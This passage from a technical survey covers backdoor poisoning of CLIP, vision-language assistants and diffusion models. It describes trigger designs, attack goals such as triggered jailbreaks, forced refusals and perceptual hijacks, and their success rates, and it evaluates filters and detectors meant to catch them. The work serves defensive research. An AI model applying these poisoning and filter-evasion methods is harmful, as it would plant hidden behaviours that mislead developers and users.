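Labels made the backdoor much easier to disable. Fine-tuning the image encoder on 5,000 labeled ImageNet images, or five per class, reduced the patch's success rate to 0%. The resulting classifier was only 12.4% accurate, but with 50,000 labeled images accuracy rose to 40.9% and the backdoor stayed inactive. This method helps only users with a fixed task, because it turns CLIP into an ordinary classifier that can no longer classify by caption.

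Verma, Bhatt and colleagues later showed in *Effective Backdoor Mitigation in Vision-Language Models Depends on the Pre-training Objective* that CleanCLIP didn't remove backdoors from models pre-trained with stronger objectives, even after extensive tuning, so the models that classify best may be the hardest to clean. One such objective combines the normal CLIP loss with self-supervised losses, much as CleanCLIP does. The result would make sense if CleanCLIP works by adding a kind of training that the model has not had before. Consistent with this explanation, when Bansal and colleagues used both kinds of loss from the start on poisoned data, the patch still succeeded 90.7% of the time.

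The other failure comes from attacks such as *BadCLIP* (Liang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), which optimizes the trigger so that triggered images already resemble the target's captions and photographs. Poisoning then has to change the model only slightly, and fine-tuning on clean data does little to reverse the change because real images of the target reinforce the same features. Liang and colleagues report that the backdoor survives CleanCLIP. Some of the effect may not depend on poisoning, as with the optimized triggers in federated learning.

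### Filtering by local density

Filters built for classifiers often work by finding poisoned examples that form a second group within a class. A web-scale dataset has no classes, and the poisoned examples are too rare to form a group in any sample of ordinary size. Huang and colleagues look for isolated examples instead.

They compare each image with a random batch of pairs and measure the distance to its k-th nearest neighbor, the k-distance. A large k-distance means that the image lies in a sparse region. One of their scores, the simplified local outlier factor (SLOF), compares an image's k-distance with those of its neighbors:

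SLOF(q) = average, over the k nearest neighbors o, of k-distance(q) / k-distance(o)

Suppose k is 2, a suspect image has a k-distance of 0.9, and its two nearest neighbors have k-distances of 0.3 and 0.45. Dividing 0.9 by each gives 3 and 2, and the score is their average, 2.5. An ordinary image with a k-distance of 0.4, whose neighbors have k-distances of 0.4 and 0.5, scores (1 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.9.

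In the experiments, k was 16 and a batch had 2,048 pairs. At a 0.01% poison rate, a batch with one poisoned image has about an 81% chance (0.9999²⁰⁴⁷) of containing no others. The image's neighbors are then all clean, and they are far away because training has pushed triggered images into a region of their own. At a 10% rate, the batch contains about 205 poisoned images, which are each other's nearest neighbors and so no longer look isolated.

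The measurements mostly agree with this account. Huang and colleagues score detection as the STEP speech experiments do, by the chance that a poisoned example ranks above a clean one. SLOF's score was 99.9% at a 0.01% poison rate but only 63.0% at a 10% rate. Raising k to 256, more than the number of poisoned images in a batch, brought the score back to almost 100%. But at a 5% rate, the score was still 99.9%, even though a batch has about 100 poisoned images, easily enough to supply 16 neighbors. Something besides rarity must therefore distinguish these images.

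When the poison rate is low, even an accurate filter can remove far more clean images than poisoned ones. At a threshold that catches 95% of the images with a patch, SLOF wrongly flags 0.25% of the clean ones. Huang and colleagues had 2.3 million pairs, about 230 of them poisoned, so a filter at this threshold would remove about 218 poisoned images and 5,750 clean ones, or 26 clean images for every poisoned one. A dataset of this size can easily spare 5,750 pairs. About a dozen poisoned images would remain, well below 75, the smallest number with which Bansal and colleagues tested their patch.

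Detectors built for classifiers did less well. The table shows detection scores for two versions of a patch attack. One pairs the patch with false captions, and the other, the clean-label version, adds the patch only to images whose captions already mention the target. ResNet-50 and ViT-B-16 are two image encoder designs. Random guessing would score 50.

| Detector | Patch, ResNet-50 | Clean-label, ResNet-50 | Patch, ViT-B-16 | Clean-label, ViT-B-16 |
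|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-backdoor learning | 27.9 | 63.5 | 29.2 | 57.8 |
| Cognitive Distillation | 97.2 | 48.7 | 8.4 | 50.3 |
| SafeCLIP's sorting step | 83.4 | 46.9 | 85.9 | 44.2 |
| SLOF | 99.9 | 97.1 | 96.4 | 71.5 |

Anti-backdoor learning relies on the loss of each example. In contrastive training, that loss also depends on which other pairs are in the batch, which makes it a noisy signal. Bansal and colleagues tried a version of this defense during training. It detected 65% of 1,500 patched images, but the attack still succeeded 99.9% of the time. The 530 images it missed would have been more than enough to implant a backdoor.

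Cognitive Distillation searches for the smallest part of an image that gives the same output as the whole. In a classifier, this part is unusually small for triggered images, because the trigger alone decides the label. Huang and colleagues found that it was unusually large in CLIP, so they reversed the rule and treated large parts as suspicious. The reversed rule works on ResNet-50, but on ViT-B-16 it scores 8.4 for the patch trigger, so the original rule would have scored 91.6. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't tell which rule to use.

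SLOF is also weaker on ViT-B-16, especially against the clean-label attack, although that attack succeeded only 19.0% of the time. Since the defender controls the training, Huang and colleagues suggest cleaning the data with a ResNet-50 model and then training any other model on what remains.

"Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining" reports that its method can clean a dataset like Conceptual Captions, which originally had 3 million image-caption pairs, within 15 minutes on four A100 GPUs. That time, about one GPU-hour in total, covers only scoring the 2.3 million pairs whose links still worked. The defender must also train a model on the poisoned data beforehand, to obtain the feature vectors, and a new model on the filtered data afterward. Each training run takes about 100 GPU-hours. On the same hardware, scoring took 4.1 hours with anti-backdoor learning and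 11.2 hours with Cognitive Distillation.

### Comparing the defenses

Huang and colleagues compared RoCLIP and SafeCLIP with a filter, based on a variant of SLOF, that discarded the most suspicious 10% of pairs before retraining. The poison rate was 0.01% for the patch, 0.07% for the clean-label patch and 0.1% for the others. All figures are percentages, and clean accuracy is from the patch experiment.

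| Defense | Patch | Clean-label patch | Blended | WaNet | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 95.0 | 75.9 | 83.8 | 17.0 |
| RoCLIP | 0.1 | 0.0 | 51.4 | 13.4 | 12.8 |
| SafeCLIP | 0.0 | 19.9 | 53.6 | 9.4 | 17.2 |
| Density filter | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 16.2 |

The filter performed best of the three. It did less well when the attacker planted three triggers with different targets, and these attacks still succeeded 15.0% of the time. Adding self-supervised losses to the retraining reduced this to 0.2%, so filtering and robust training can complement each other.

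The figures for SafeCLIP are hard to reconcile with those of its designers, Yang and colleagues, who measured a 0.3% success rate for Blended on the same dataset at a higher poison rate, 0.15%. The gap is wider for the one-image attack, which has no trigger. Yang and colleagues report that it never succeeded, while Huang and colleagues report that it always did. Yang and colleagues divided about 1,500 poisoned pairs among 16 chosen images, roughly 94 each, whereas Huang and colleagues used about 230 for a single image. That could explain some of the gap for the one-image attack, but not the gap for Blended.

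This comparison leaves out CleanCLIP, whose results come from models with different training settings. CleanCLIP also solves a different problem, since it needs clean pairs but no access to the original data. Nearly all these experiments use models that reach less than 20% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 59.6% for OpenAI's CLIP. This is a limitation because Carlini and Terzis found larger models easier to backdoor, so a defense that works on a small model may not be enough for a strong one. When Bansal and colleagues applied CleanCLIP to the backdoored version of OpenAI's model, using 250,000 clean pairs, the attack still succeeded 17% of the time.

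Huang and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the filter and trains the model to give poisoned images a low SLOF score. Detection improved slightly. The test has limited relevance because the attack adds a term to the victim's loss. A data poisoner can't do that, and an attacker who can has no need to get past a data filter. A more relevant test would use poisoned images designed to have close neighbors in the dataset.

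### A backdoor that nobody planted

When Huang and colleagues ranked the images in the unpoisoned Conceptual Captions dataset, some of the most suspicious were nearly identical pictures of a birthday cake with candles in the shape of a number. They appear 798 times, about 0.03% of the data, always with the same caption. That is more than ten times the 75 examples that were enough for a deliberate backdoor.

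To test whether models had learned the cake as a trigger, they adapted Neural Cleanse, using the suspicious caption as the target instead of a class. The pattern they recovered made their own model match 92.4% of ImageNet test images to the cake caption, and a pattern recovered from a public model trained on a larger dataset did so for 98.9%. Two control searches, with "great white shark" as the target, produced patterns that worked 45.4% and 13.1% of the time.

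The controls were not quite equal, because the cake search started from a picture of the cake and the shark searches started from random noise. Starting the shark searches from a real photo of a shark might work better. Even so, the method found a suspicious pattern only because the density filter had first supplied a caption to look for. Without that caption, a defender would have to search an unlimited number of possible captions.

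## Vision-language assistants

CLIP only scores how well a caption fits an image, whereas a vision-language assistant writes answers to questions about an image, such as what has stopped at an intersection. Many assistants reuse CLIP's image encoder and could inherit a backdoor from it. But most backdoor research on assistants starts with a clean encoder and plants the backdoor later, while a developer trains the model to follow instructions. The attacker can then try to make the assistant produce any text, such as a refusal, an advertisement or a false description.

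### How an assistant learns to answer

These assistants are built like speech language models, but with a vision encoder instead of an audio encoder before the connector and language model. LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023, converts each image into 576 vectors, called image tokens, one for each small square of the image.

In instruction tuning, the developer trains the model on examples that each contain an image, an instruction and a good response. The loss for one example is:

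loss = −Σ log p(word t | image, instruction, words before t)

If the response has two words and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, the loss is 0.69 + 0.22 = 0.91. Developers often freeze the vision encoder and tune only the other two parts. A data poisoner adds a trigger to some of the images or instructions and rewrites the matching responses. Ordinary training then teaches the model to associate the trigger with the rewritten responses. Some companies offer tuning as a service and train on whatever data customers upload, so an attacker can easily submit poisoned examples.

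### Five goals for an attacker

*BackdoorVLM* (2025), a suite released in November 2025, compares 12 attacks on LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Three of the attacks use text triggers, five use image triggers and four combine the two. The BackdoorVLM team tuned each model on 20,000 clean examples plus 200 poisoned ones, for a poison rate of about 1%, or 1,000 poisoned ones, for about 5%. They defined five goals:

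| Goal | Example of a triggered reply | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted refusal | Asked about the color of a bird's belly, the model declines to answer | The reply is exactly one fixed refusal sentence |
| Malicious injection | A correct description, followed by "Bad model with backdoor injection." | The reply ends with exactly that sentence |
| Jailbreak | Instructions for building a bomb, which the model would otherwise refuse to give | The reply follows the template "Sure, here is" |
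| Concept substitution | A banana has stopped at the intersection | "Banana" appears where "car" should be |
| Perceptual hijack | Asked about a dog in a photo, the model describes the Mona Lisa | The reply names the main subject of the attacker's picture |

All five criteria look for particular words, so no person or language model judged the replies.

The next table gives attack success rates in percent at a poison rate of about 1%, first for LLaVA and then for Qwen. The word trigger is "BadMagic", inserted at a random point in the instruction. The patch trigger is a 30-by-30-pixel square of random noise at a random position. The familiar Blended and SIG triggers cover the whole image, Blended with a faint Hello Kitty picture and SIG with a wave pattern.

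| Trigger | Refusal | Injection | Jailbreak | Concept | Hijack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 100.0 / 99.9 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 99.7 / 100.0 | 73.0 / 77.5 | 98.4 / 99.0 |
| Patch | 0.0 / 5.2 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 32.3 / 37.2 | 17.1 / 19.9 | 0.6 / 3.0 |
| Blended | 97.3 / 64.3 | 93.5 / 29.9 | 95.4 / 69.0 | 70.2 / 36.3 | 93.8 / 72.2 |
| SIG | 0.0 / 14.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 31.0 / 34.6 | 25.1 / 23.4 | 8.6 / 4.5 |
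| Word and patch | 100.0 / 100.0 | 99.2 / 99.9 | 99.9 / 99.6 | 77.5 / 38.8 | 98.7 / 98.5 |

The patch fails almost completely here, although it succeeds against image classifiers at the same poison rate. The team suggests that Blended does better because it alters a large area. That can't be the whole explanation, since SIG also covers the entire image and never succeeded more than 34.6% of the time at this rate. The team attributes SIG's failure to the models' robustness to wave patterns, but at a 5% poison rate SIG succeeded 98.8% of the time for refusal on LLaVA.

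### A reversal or a higher threshold

With a 5% poison rate and the same parts of LLaVA tuned, the patch's success rate for refusal rose from 0% to 99.3%. *BackdoorVLM* reports 99.0% in a separate table for what looks like the same setup. So the patch can work for this goal, but it needs more poisoned examples than it does in a classifier, or more training on them. When the team kept the poison rate at 1% and trained for up to five epochs instead of two, the patch also began to work for goals that concern only the wording of the reply.

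The number of poisoned images may matter more than the percentage. A poison rate of 1% meant 500 images in the CIFAR-10 experiments but only 200 here. Placing the patch at random positions probably also raises the number needed. Carlini and Terzis found that CLIP learned a patch from 75 poisoned images only if the patch stayed in one corner.

The triggers rank the same way on Otter, another assistant. In *Robust Anti-Backdoor Instruction Tuning in LVLMs*, Xun, Liang and colleagues (2025) poisoned 1% of Otter's tuning data. On two sets of photographs, the patch succeeded 13.9% and 15.6% of the time, and Blended 90.6% and 95.4%. If they used all 2.8 million examples in the dataset they describe, they poisoned 28,000, and a threshold of a few hundred would not explain the patch's low success rates. But they report a training time of about 20 minutes, so they probably used a small part of the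 dataset.

The results at 5% rule out the simplest version of the idea that the patch fails because the frozen vision encoder, trained to recognize objects, discards a square of noise. The table shows the patch's success rates on LLaVA when the team tuned different parts of the model in full.

| Parts tuned | Refusal | Injection | Jailbreak | Concept | Hijack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder only | 99.8 | 86.8 | 97.1 | 41.4 | 85.6 |
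| Language model only | 99.6 | 91.6 | 97.1 | 64.0 | 45.7 |
| Language model and connector | 99.3 | 95.5 | 97.1 | 64.8 | 59.5 |
| All three | 99.9 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 77.1 | 98.4 |

A frozen encoder evidently passes on enough information about the patch for the language model to learn a refusal. For perceptual hijack, where the model has to respond as if shown a different picture, freezing the encoder lowers the attack success rate by almost 40 percentage points. Freezing may also raise the number of poisoned examples needed for the other goals. Testing that would take a run at 1% poisoning with the encoder unfrozen, but the suite compares tuned parts only at 5%.

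The evidence therefore suggests a higher threshold for refusal, injection and jailbreak. For perceptual hijack, Blended still has a large lead over the patch even at 5%, with 98.1% against 65.4% in the same runs. Those runs cover only LLaVA, so the threshold for Qwen is unknown.

### When the trigger has two parts

Training a model on examples that contain both a trigger word and an image patch does not ensure that the backdoor needs both to activate. An attacker might want it to need both because this would make accidental discovery less likely. On LLaVA, the word alone caused a refusal 100% of the time and the patch alone 0%. The figures were 99.3% and 0% for injection, and 99.9% and 0% for jailbreak. BackdoorVLM concludes that text overwhelms images in a combined trigger.

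The comparison between the word and the patch was uneven, because the same kind of patch also scored 0% for refusal and injection when it was the only trigger. Pairing the word with Blended, which works well alone on LLaVA, would be a better test. The model also didn't need to learn to use both parts of the trigger, because the word alone always predicted the attacker's response in the training examples.

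To train the models to require both triggers, the team then added two copies of each poisoned example, one with only the word and one with only the image trigger, both with normal responses. On Qwen, the word alone now caused a refusal 9.8% of the time and the full trigger 93.6%, so the model had learned to depend on the patch. LLaVA mostly had not, with 79.1% for the word and 81.7% for both. But with VL-Trojan, an attack that optimizes both its patch and its text, the text alone activated LLaVA's backdoor 9.3% of the time and the full trigger 98.8%. Text seems to be the easier cue to learn, but the models can use the image when the text alone no longer determines the response.

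Text triggers also need to be distinctive to work reliably. In *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models from Domain Shift*, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2024) poisoned 0.5% of the data for a third assistant, OpenFlamingo. A trigger of six ordinary characters succeeded 4.8% of the time and one of 12 characters 54.4%, while six characters that included rare symbols succeeded more than 99% of the time. "BadMagic" is distinctive because clean instructions almost never contain it.

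### Why changing one word is harder

Concept substitution had the lowest success rates for nearly every effective trigger. A fixed refusal is the same string each time, so the model only has to detect the trigger and output that string. To swap "car" for "banana", it has to find the car, answer the question sensibly and change one word. Most words in the poisoned response are the same as in a normal one, so only a small part of the loss trains the backdoor, while the clean examples continue to train the model to use the word "car" for cars.

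The models also made the swap when the trigger was absent. After training with the patch at 1%, LLaVA made the substitution 17.1% of the time with the trigger and 11.2% without it, so the trigger added only 5.9 points. When the trigger was the natural-sounding sentence "I watched this 3D movie.", Qwen made the substitution 18.2% of the time with it and 8.1% without. Shadowcast, which disguises pictures of one concept as another, scored 0% on both models. It was designed for related concepts, not pairs as different as a car and a banana.

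### What the scores leave out

The jailbreak rates need a baseline. Before poisoning, LLaVA already complied with 35.6% of the harmful requests, compared with 7.5% for Qwen, so the patch's 32.3% success rate shows almost nothing. The better comparison is the same poisoned model without the trigger, which complied 26.1% of the time.

The poisoned data includes harmful requests without a trigger, paired with refusals, to keep the backdoor hidden. For successful triggers, LLaVA's compliance with harmful requests fell to 0% when the trigger was absent. An owner who tested the model only on harmful requests without the trigger would conclude that tuning had made it safer.

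Template matching also measures how a reply begins instead of how much harm it could do. It would count a reply that starts with "Sure, here is" and continues with nonsense as a jailbreak, but might miss one that gives real instructions after a different opening. This makes the 35.6% baseline especially uncertain, because the original LLaVA had never been trained to use the template.

The fixed sentences for refusal and injection leave less room for dispute, but they make these goals unusually easy to learn and score. An attack that produced a different polite excuse each time would need a looser test, which would also count some genuine refusals as successful attacks.

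Measures of clean performance can also mislead. *BackdoorVLM* scores captions with CIDEr, which compares the phrases in a caption with those in human-written captions and gives more weight to distinctive phrases. After tuning on poisoned data, LLaVA's score rose from 106 to about 126, and Qwen's from 38 to about 138. The scores rose because the tuning data taught the models to write captions in the style CIDEr rewards, not because the models became better at describing pictures. *BackdoorVLM* warns that response format can change the score substantially.

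Accuracy on questions about images fell slightly, from 76.7 to about 75.2 for LLaVA and from 83.1 to about 81.7 for Qwen. The baselines are the original models, so the drop could come from the tuning, the poison or both. A model tuned on the same 20,000 examples without the poison would separate the two effects. Xun and colleagues included such a control and found that the patch lowered Otter's caption score only from 36.1 to 35.9.

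### When users' pictures look different

*BackdoorVLM* tests its triggers on photographs much like those in the poisoned data, but an attacker may have to poison a model with images unlike those it will see in use. To simulate this, Liang and colleagues used an image generator to redraw the attacker's training pictures in other styles, then tested the model on ordinary photographs.

With training pictures in an expressionist style, the patch succeeded 7.7% of the time on COCO photographs and Blended 99.2%. With a realist style, the figures were 14.3% and 98.4%. The researchers also report a generalization score, in effect the success rate on users' data divided by the rate on the attacker's. The patch scored 0.08 in the expressionist test, which implies that it would have succeeded about 96% of the time without the change of style. (The signs in the published formula appear to be reversed,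 because as printed it gives 1 to every attack that gets weaker.)

So even a patch above its threshold can fail when the surrounding images change. This is a different problem from having too few poisoned examples, and a benchmark that draws its training and test images from the same source will not detect it. Liang and colleagues also designed an attack, MABA, to survive such shifts. It puts symbols around words and places the image trigger in the regions that most influence the answer. They report a success rate above 97% with 0.2% of the data poisoned.

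### Filtering the tuning data

*BackdoorVLM* tests no defenses, which it lists as a limitation. No newer suite seems to have filled this gap, though several separate studies have tried to. One group of defenses relies on attention, the weights that determine how much a language model draws on each token when it writes the next one.

Rong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning*, noticed that a patch pulls attention away from the rest of the image. Their filter, BYE, measures this with entropy:

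H = −Σ a log a

Here a is the attention on one image token. If the model spreads its attention evenly over LLaVA's 576 tokens, the entropy H is 6.36. If it divides all its attention equally among four tokens that contain the patch, H is 1.39. BYE tunes the model on the suspect data and records the entropy for every training image. It then selects the layers in which the values form two well-separated groups, discards the images in the low-entropy group and tunes a fresh model on the rest.

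Rong and colleagues poisoned 10% of four datasets with a small black square. On LLaVA-1.5, the BYE filter lowered the attack success rate from 82.8–99.9% to at most 1.4%. On InternVL2.5, 6.9–12.4% of attacks still succeeded. Placing several patches in one image to divide the model's attention didn't defeat the filter.

On the Flickr30k captions, BYE missed 19.7% of the poisoned examples for LLaVA. That left about 197 patched images in the data, yet the attack succeeded only 1.4% of the time. This agrees with *BackdoorVLM*, in which 200 patched images also failed to plant a backdoor in LLaVA. However, the examples a filter misses may be unusually weak.

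When a trigger covers the whole image, attention has no single region to collapse onto. *TCAP* (Liu, Fang and Cong, 2026) tests BYE on such triggers and on newer assistants, and compares it with the paper's own filter. The filter splits each attention head's weights into shares for the system instructions, the image and the user's question. In a few heads, a trigger changes these shares sharply. The filter finds heads in which the system instructions' share separates into groups, then combines those heads' votes on each example. The table shows precision and recall, in percent, on a set of science questions of which 10% are poisoned.

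| Model | Trigger | BYE | TCAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5 | Patch | 99.7 / 96.1 | 100.0 / 100.0 |
| InternVL2.5 | Blended | 0.0 / 0.0 | 100.0 / 96.7 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | Patch | 6.1 / 7.4 | 100.0 / 99.8 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | Blended | 1.6 / 14.3 | 100.0 / 97.7 |
| Qwen3-VL | Patch | 14.5 / 99.9 | 97.2 / 95.7 |
| Qwen3-VL | Blended | 9.3 / 54.2 | 97.2 / 93.0 |

The first row confirms the original result for BYE on InternVL2.5. On Qwen3-VL, BYE found nearly every patch, but only by discarding about 69% of the training data. It did worst against Blended on LLaVA-NeXT, discarding more than 90% of the data and keeping mostly poison. The model tuned on the remaining data answered no clean question correctly and gave the attacker's output every time. Liu and colleagues explain that Blended can raise entropy instead of lowering it, so the low-entropy group that BYE discards consists of clean images.

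TCAP also handles text triggers. After filtering, no attack succeeded when the trigger was "Hello!" at the start of the question, but 23.9% of attacks on InternVL2.5 still succeeded when the trigger was a particular sentence structure.

Both filters were tested with a high poison rate and a single fixed output, "Backdoor Attack!". Concept substitution would be a harder test, because a model that changes one word of its output must still attend to the scene. A poison rate of 1% would also make the suspicious group much smaller and harder to detect.

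### Safer training and later repair

Xun and colleagues leave the suspect examples in the data and change how the model is trained. Their method, RobustIT, flips images, alters their colors, drops words and substitutes synonyms, and penalizes the model if its internal features change as a result. It also suppresses the connector channels that respond most strongly. RobustIT reduced the success rates of seven attacks on Otter to at most 3.4% and increased training time by about 14%. On COCO, for example, the success rate of Blended fell from 95.4% to 0.9%. The result for the patch attack is less informative because that attack hardly worked even without the defense.

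Some of the remaining successes may not be caused by the backdoor, since 0.9% is no higher than the 1.2% that an unpoisoned model scored on the same COCO test. None of the seven attacks was designed to evade RobustIT, and a trigger that looks the same after flipping and recoloring might succeed more often. *A Patch-based Cross-view Regularized Framework for Backdoor Defense* (2026) takes a similar approach, altering blocks of the image and penalizing differences in the output. It is aimed at low to moderate poison rates.

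Repairing a finished model looks harder. *Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that an attack using a poisoned connector still succeeded at least 98.5% of the time after five epochs of fine-tuning on clean images, and more than 80% of the time after 20 epochs. When 20% of the connector was pruned, the success rate was still at least 98.2%. In image classifiers, fine-pruning reduced the success rate of BadNets to about 10%, though the attacks differ, so this isn't a direct comparison. A plausible reason for the resistance is that the connector uses the same mapping for the backdoor and for ordinary images, so a repair strong enough to remove the backdoor can also damage how the model handles ordinary images.

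A defender can also clean each image when a user submits it. Rong and colleagues tested ZIP, which does this, on LLaVA. ZIP cut the patch's success rate on science questions from 97.3% to 66.5% but also lowered accuracy by almost 12 points. SRD, which *Under the Skin* (2026) lists among defenses for these models, uses reinforcement learning to choose how to perturb the image.

### Checking a downloaded model

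Someone who downloads a tuned assistant has neither the training data nor the trigger. Ge, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EntropyScan*, compare such a model with the developer's official version, using 200 clean images. They look at the language model's first layer, rescale the attention on the image tokens so that it adds up to 1, and compute a different kind of entropy:

H = 1 − Σ p²

With four tokens, even attention gives 0.75, while shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 0.48. The detector's score is the probability that a random reading from the suspect model is further from the official model's median than a random reading from the official model is. The detector flags the suspect model if this score is 0.8 or higher.

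Ge and colleagues tested 96 backdoored and 96 clean models, all tuned from LLaVA-1.5 or Otter. EntropyScan detected 97.3% of the backdoored models and flagged no clean ones. Activation clustering, which they adapted from image classifiers, also detected every model with a VL-Trojan backdoor. It detected 9.4% of the models attacked with one version of Shadowcast and none of those attacked with the other, while EntropyScan detected 87.5% and 93.8%. Poisoned models can therefore be easy or nearly impossible to separate by their features, depending on the attack.

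The detector is weaker when less of the data is poisoned. With 0.14% poisoned, Shadowcast succeeded 16.2% of the time and the average score was 0.77, below the detection threshold. At 0.57%, the attack succeeded almost half the time and the average score was only 0.84. Ge and colleagues also tested an attacker who trains the model to keep its attention looking normal. The strongest setting of this attack lowered the average score from 0.91 to 0.81 and the success rate from 80.9% to 70.3%. They take this as a sign of resilience, but an average of 0.81 is so close to the threshold that some of these models may well pass as clean.

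The absence of false alarms also depends on which clean models were tested. Each had the same training settings as a backdoored one. Tuning an assistant for much longer, or on X-rays instead of photographs, could change its attention without planting a backdoor, and these tests don't show whether EntropyScan would flag such a model.

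## Diffusion and text-to-image models

A text-to-image model draws a picture from a typed prompt. Many of these models, including the openly available Stable Diffusion, are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove a little of it at a time. Because the output is a picture rather than a class or a sentence, a tester must first decide what it has to contain for an attack to count as successful. *BackdoorDM*, a benchmark by Lin and colleagues that compares nine attacks and four defenses, is the fullest treatment of this question so far.

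### Drawing by removing noise

During training, the developer mixes each image with random noise:

noisy image = √s × image + √(1 − s) × noise

The value s falls from almost 1 (all image) to almost 0 (all noise) over many steps. Suppose a pixel's value is 0.8, its random noise draw is −0.4, and s is 0.25. The noisy pixel is then 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.866 × (−0.4) = 0.054. The network takes the noisy image and the step number as input and predicts the noise. If it predicts −0.3, the squared error for this pixel is 0.01. If it predicts −0.4, reversing the formula recovers the original 0.8.

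To generate an image, the model starts with random noise, then repeatedly estimates the noise in the image and removes a fraction of it, often over several dozen steps. A text encoder converts the prompt into vectors that guide each estimate. Cross-attention layers in the denoising network let each region of the image use the words relevant to it. For "a dog with a ball", the region that is becoming the dog relies mostly on the word "dog".

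### Triggers in the noise and in the prompt

The starting noise and the prompt are both inputs, and either can carry a trigger. For a noise trigger, the attacker fine-tunes the network on a second kind of mixture:

noisy image = √s × target + √(1 − s) × noise + c × trigger

Here c rises from 0 to 1 as s falls, so at the last step only noise and the trigger remain. The network learns to turn noise stamped with the trigger into the attacker's picture, while still turning ordinary noise into ordinary pictures. *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models* (2025) points out that most detectors designed for classifiers can't be applied directly to such a model.

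Image services usually generate the noise themselves, so an attacker who can only type a prompt can't use a noise trigger but can use a prompt trigger. *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) tests a defense against prompt triggers that range from an invisible zero-width space and a Cyrillic letter "o" to the phrases "beautiful cat" and "cool car". Users are unlikely to type the first two by accident, but many will type "beautiful cat". This makes that backdoor easy to activate unnoticed, but also likely to activate when the attacker doesn't want it to.

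When a model edits an existing picture, attackers can also put the trigger in that picture. *BadBlocks* (2025) describes Gungnir, an attack that uses the picture's style as the trigger.

### Nine attacks, five targets

Four of the attacks in *BackdoorDM* put the trigger in the noise and usually aim at one fixed picture. They are BadDiffusion, TrojDiff, an attack with an invisible trigger, and VillanDiffusion, which also works with prompts. The other five act through the prompt, and they differ in what the attacker alters:

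- RickRolling retrains the text encoder so that a prompt with the trigger gets the vectors of a prompt the attacker chose.
- BadT2I fine-tunes the denoising network.
- The personalization attack uses a few photos to teach the model that a trigger phrase means a different object. It comes in two versions. Textual inversion learns only a new word vector, and DreamBooth retrains the network.
- EvilEdit calculates new values for the cross-attention matrices, so that the trigger phrase has the same effect as the target's name. It needs no training data.
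- BiBadDiff adds doctored images and captions to the training data, as BadNets does with images and labels.

Lin and colleagues sort the attackers' aims into five target types. For a triggered prompt that asks for a dog on a beach, they might look like this:

| Target type | What the model draws | What should survive from the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed image | The same cartoon every time | Nothing |
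| Patch | A dog on a beach, with a logo in one corner | The whole scene |
| Added object | A dog on a beach, with a zebra beside it | The whole scene |
| Replaced object | A cat on a beach | The beach |
| Style | A dog on a beach, as a black-and-white photo | The dog and the beach |

An image classifier can only give a wrong label, so a single definition of success covers every attack on it. Here an attack can produce the cat and lose the beach. The common framework in *BackdoorDM* treats the attacks as variations on one training problem, and in simplified form the attacker minimizes:

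loss = clean error + λ₁ × target error + λ₂ × preservation error

The clean error is large if the model draws the wrong thing when the trigger is absent. The target error is large if a triggered prompt fails to produce the attacker's content, and the preservation error is large if the trigger changes anything else in the image. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the target and preservation errors count. If the attacker wants a fixed image, there is nothing to preserve, so λ₂ is zero. If the attacker wants to replace one object with another, they can reduce both of these errors together by training the model to respond to the triggered prompt "three black dogs" with whatever the original model gives for "three black cats".

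### Scoring "Three black dogs"

Each error has a matching score. The attack success rate measures how often the attacker's content appears, clean accuracy measures how well the model follows prompts without a trigger, and the preservation rate measures how much of the rest of a triggered prompt still appears in the image. For all three, Lin and colleagues give each image to GPT-4o, a commercial model from OpenAI, and ask it questions about the contents.

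Take the prompt "Three black dogs" and a backdoor that turns dogs into cats. The question for attack success is whether the picture shows a cat. The questions for preservation are whether there are three animals and whether they are black. Suppose the model draws four pictures from the triggered prompt:

| Picture | Success | Preservation |
|---|---|---|
| Three black cats | 1 | 2 of 2 |
| Two black cats | 1 | 1 of 2 |
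| One white cat | 1 | 0 of 2 |
| Three black dogs | 0 | 2 of 2 |

The attack success rate is 75% and the preservation rate is 62.5%. The attack failed on the last picture, so the model drew what the user asked for and the picture gets the full preservation score. An attack that never works would therefore have a high preservation rate. An attacker wants both success and preservation in the same picture, and multiplying the two scores for each picture before averaging gives only 37.5%.

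### Replaced objects

The table shows the scores, in percent, for replaced-object attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The last column is calculated from the first two and gives the lowest and highest possible average of success times preservation, assuming both scores come from the same pictures.

| Attack | Success | Preservation | Clean accuracy | Both at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RickRolling | 96.8 | 5.5 | 83.4 | 2.3 to 5.5 |
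| Textual inversion | 88.7 | 30.3 | 84.3 | 19.0 to 30.3 |
| EvilEdit | 61.1 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 46.4 to 61.1 |
| DreamBooth | 51.3 | 60.2 | 70.9 | 11.5 to 51.3 |
| BadT2I | 40.3 | 82.2 | 83.9 | 22.5 to 40.3 |

RickRolling has the highest success rate but by far the lowest preservation rate. It replaces the meaning of the entire prompt with the attacker's, so a user who asks for three black dogs in the snow might get one cat in no particular setting, and would probably notice. EvilEdit changes the meaning of only one phrase. Its worst case on the combined score is better than the best case for RickRolling, textual inversion or BadT2I. Only DreamBooth could in principle match EvilEdit, but DreamBooth's clean accuracy is about 12 points lower than that of the other attacks.

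On Stable Diffusion 2.0, success rates fall to 83.7% for RickRolling, 52.6% for EvilEdit, 8.3% for BadT2I and 4.4% for DreamBooth. BadT2I's preservation rate rises from 82.2% to 92.0%, as one would expect if most of its pictures were now ordinary. The published results for this version list the same success and preservation rates, 67.7% and 67.09%, for textual inversion and BadT2I's patch attack, so at least one pair is probably a copying error.

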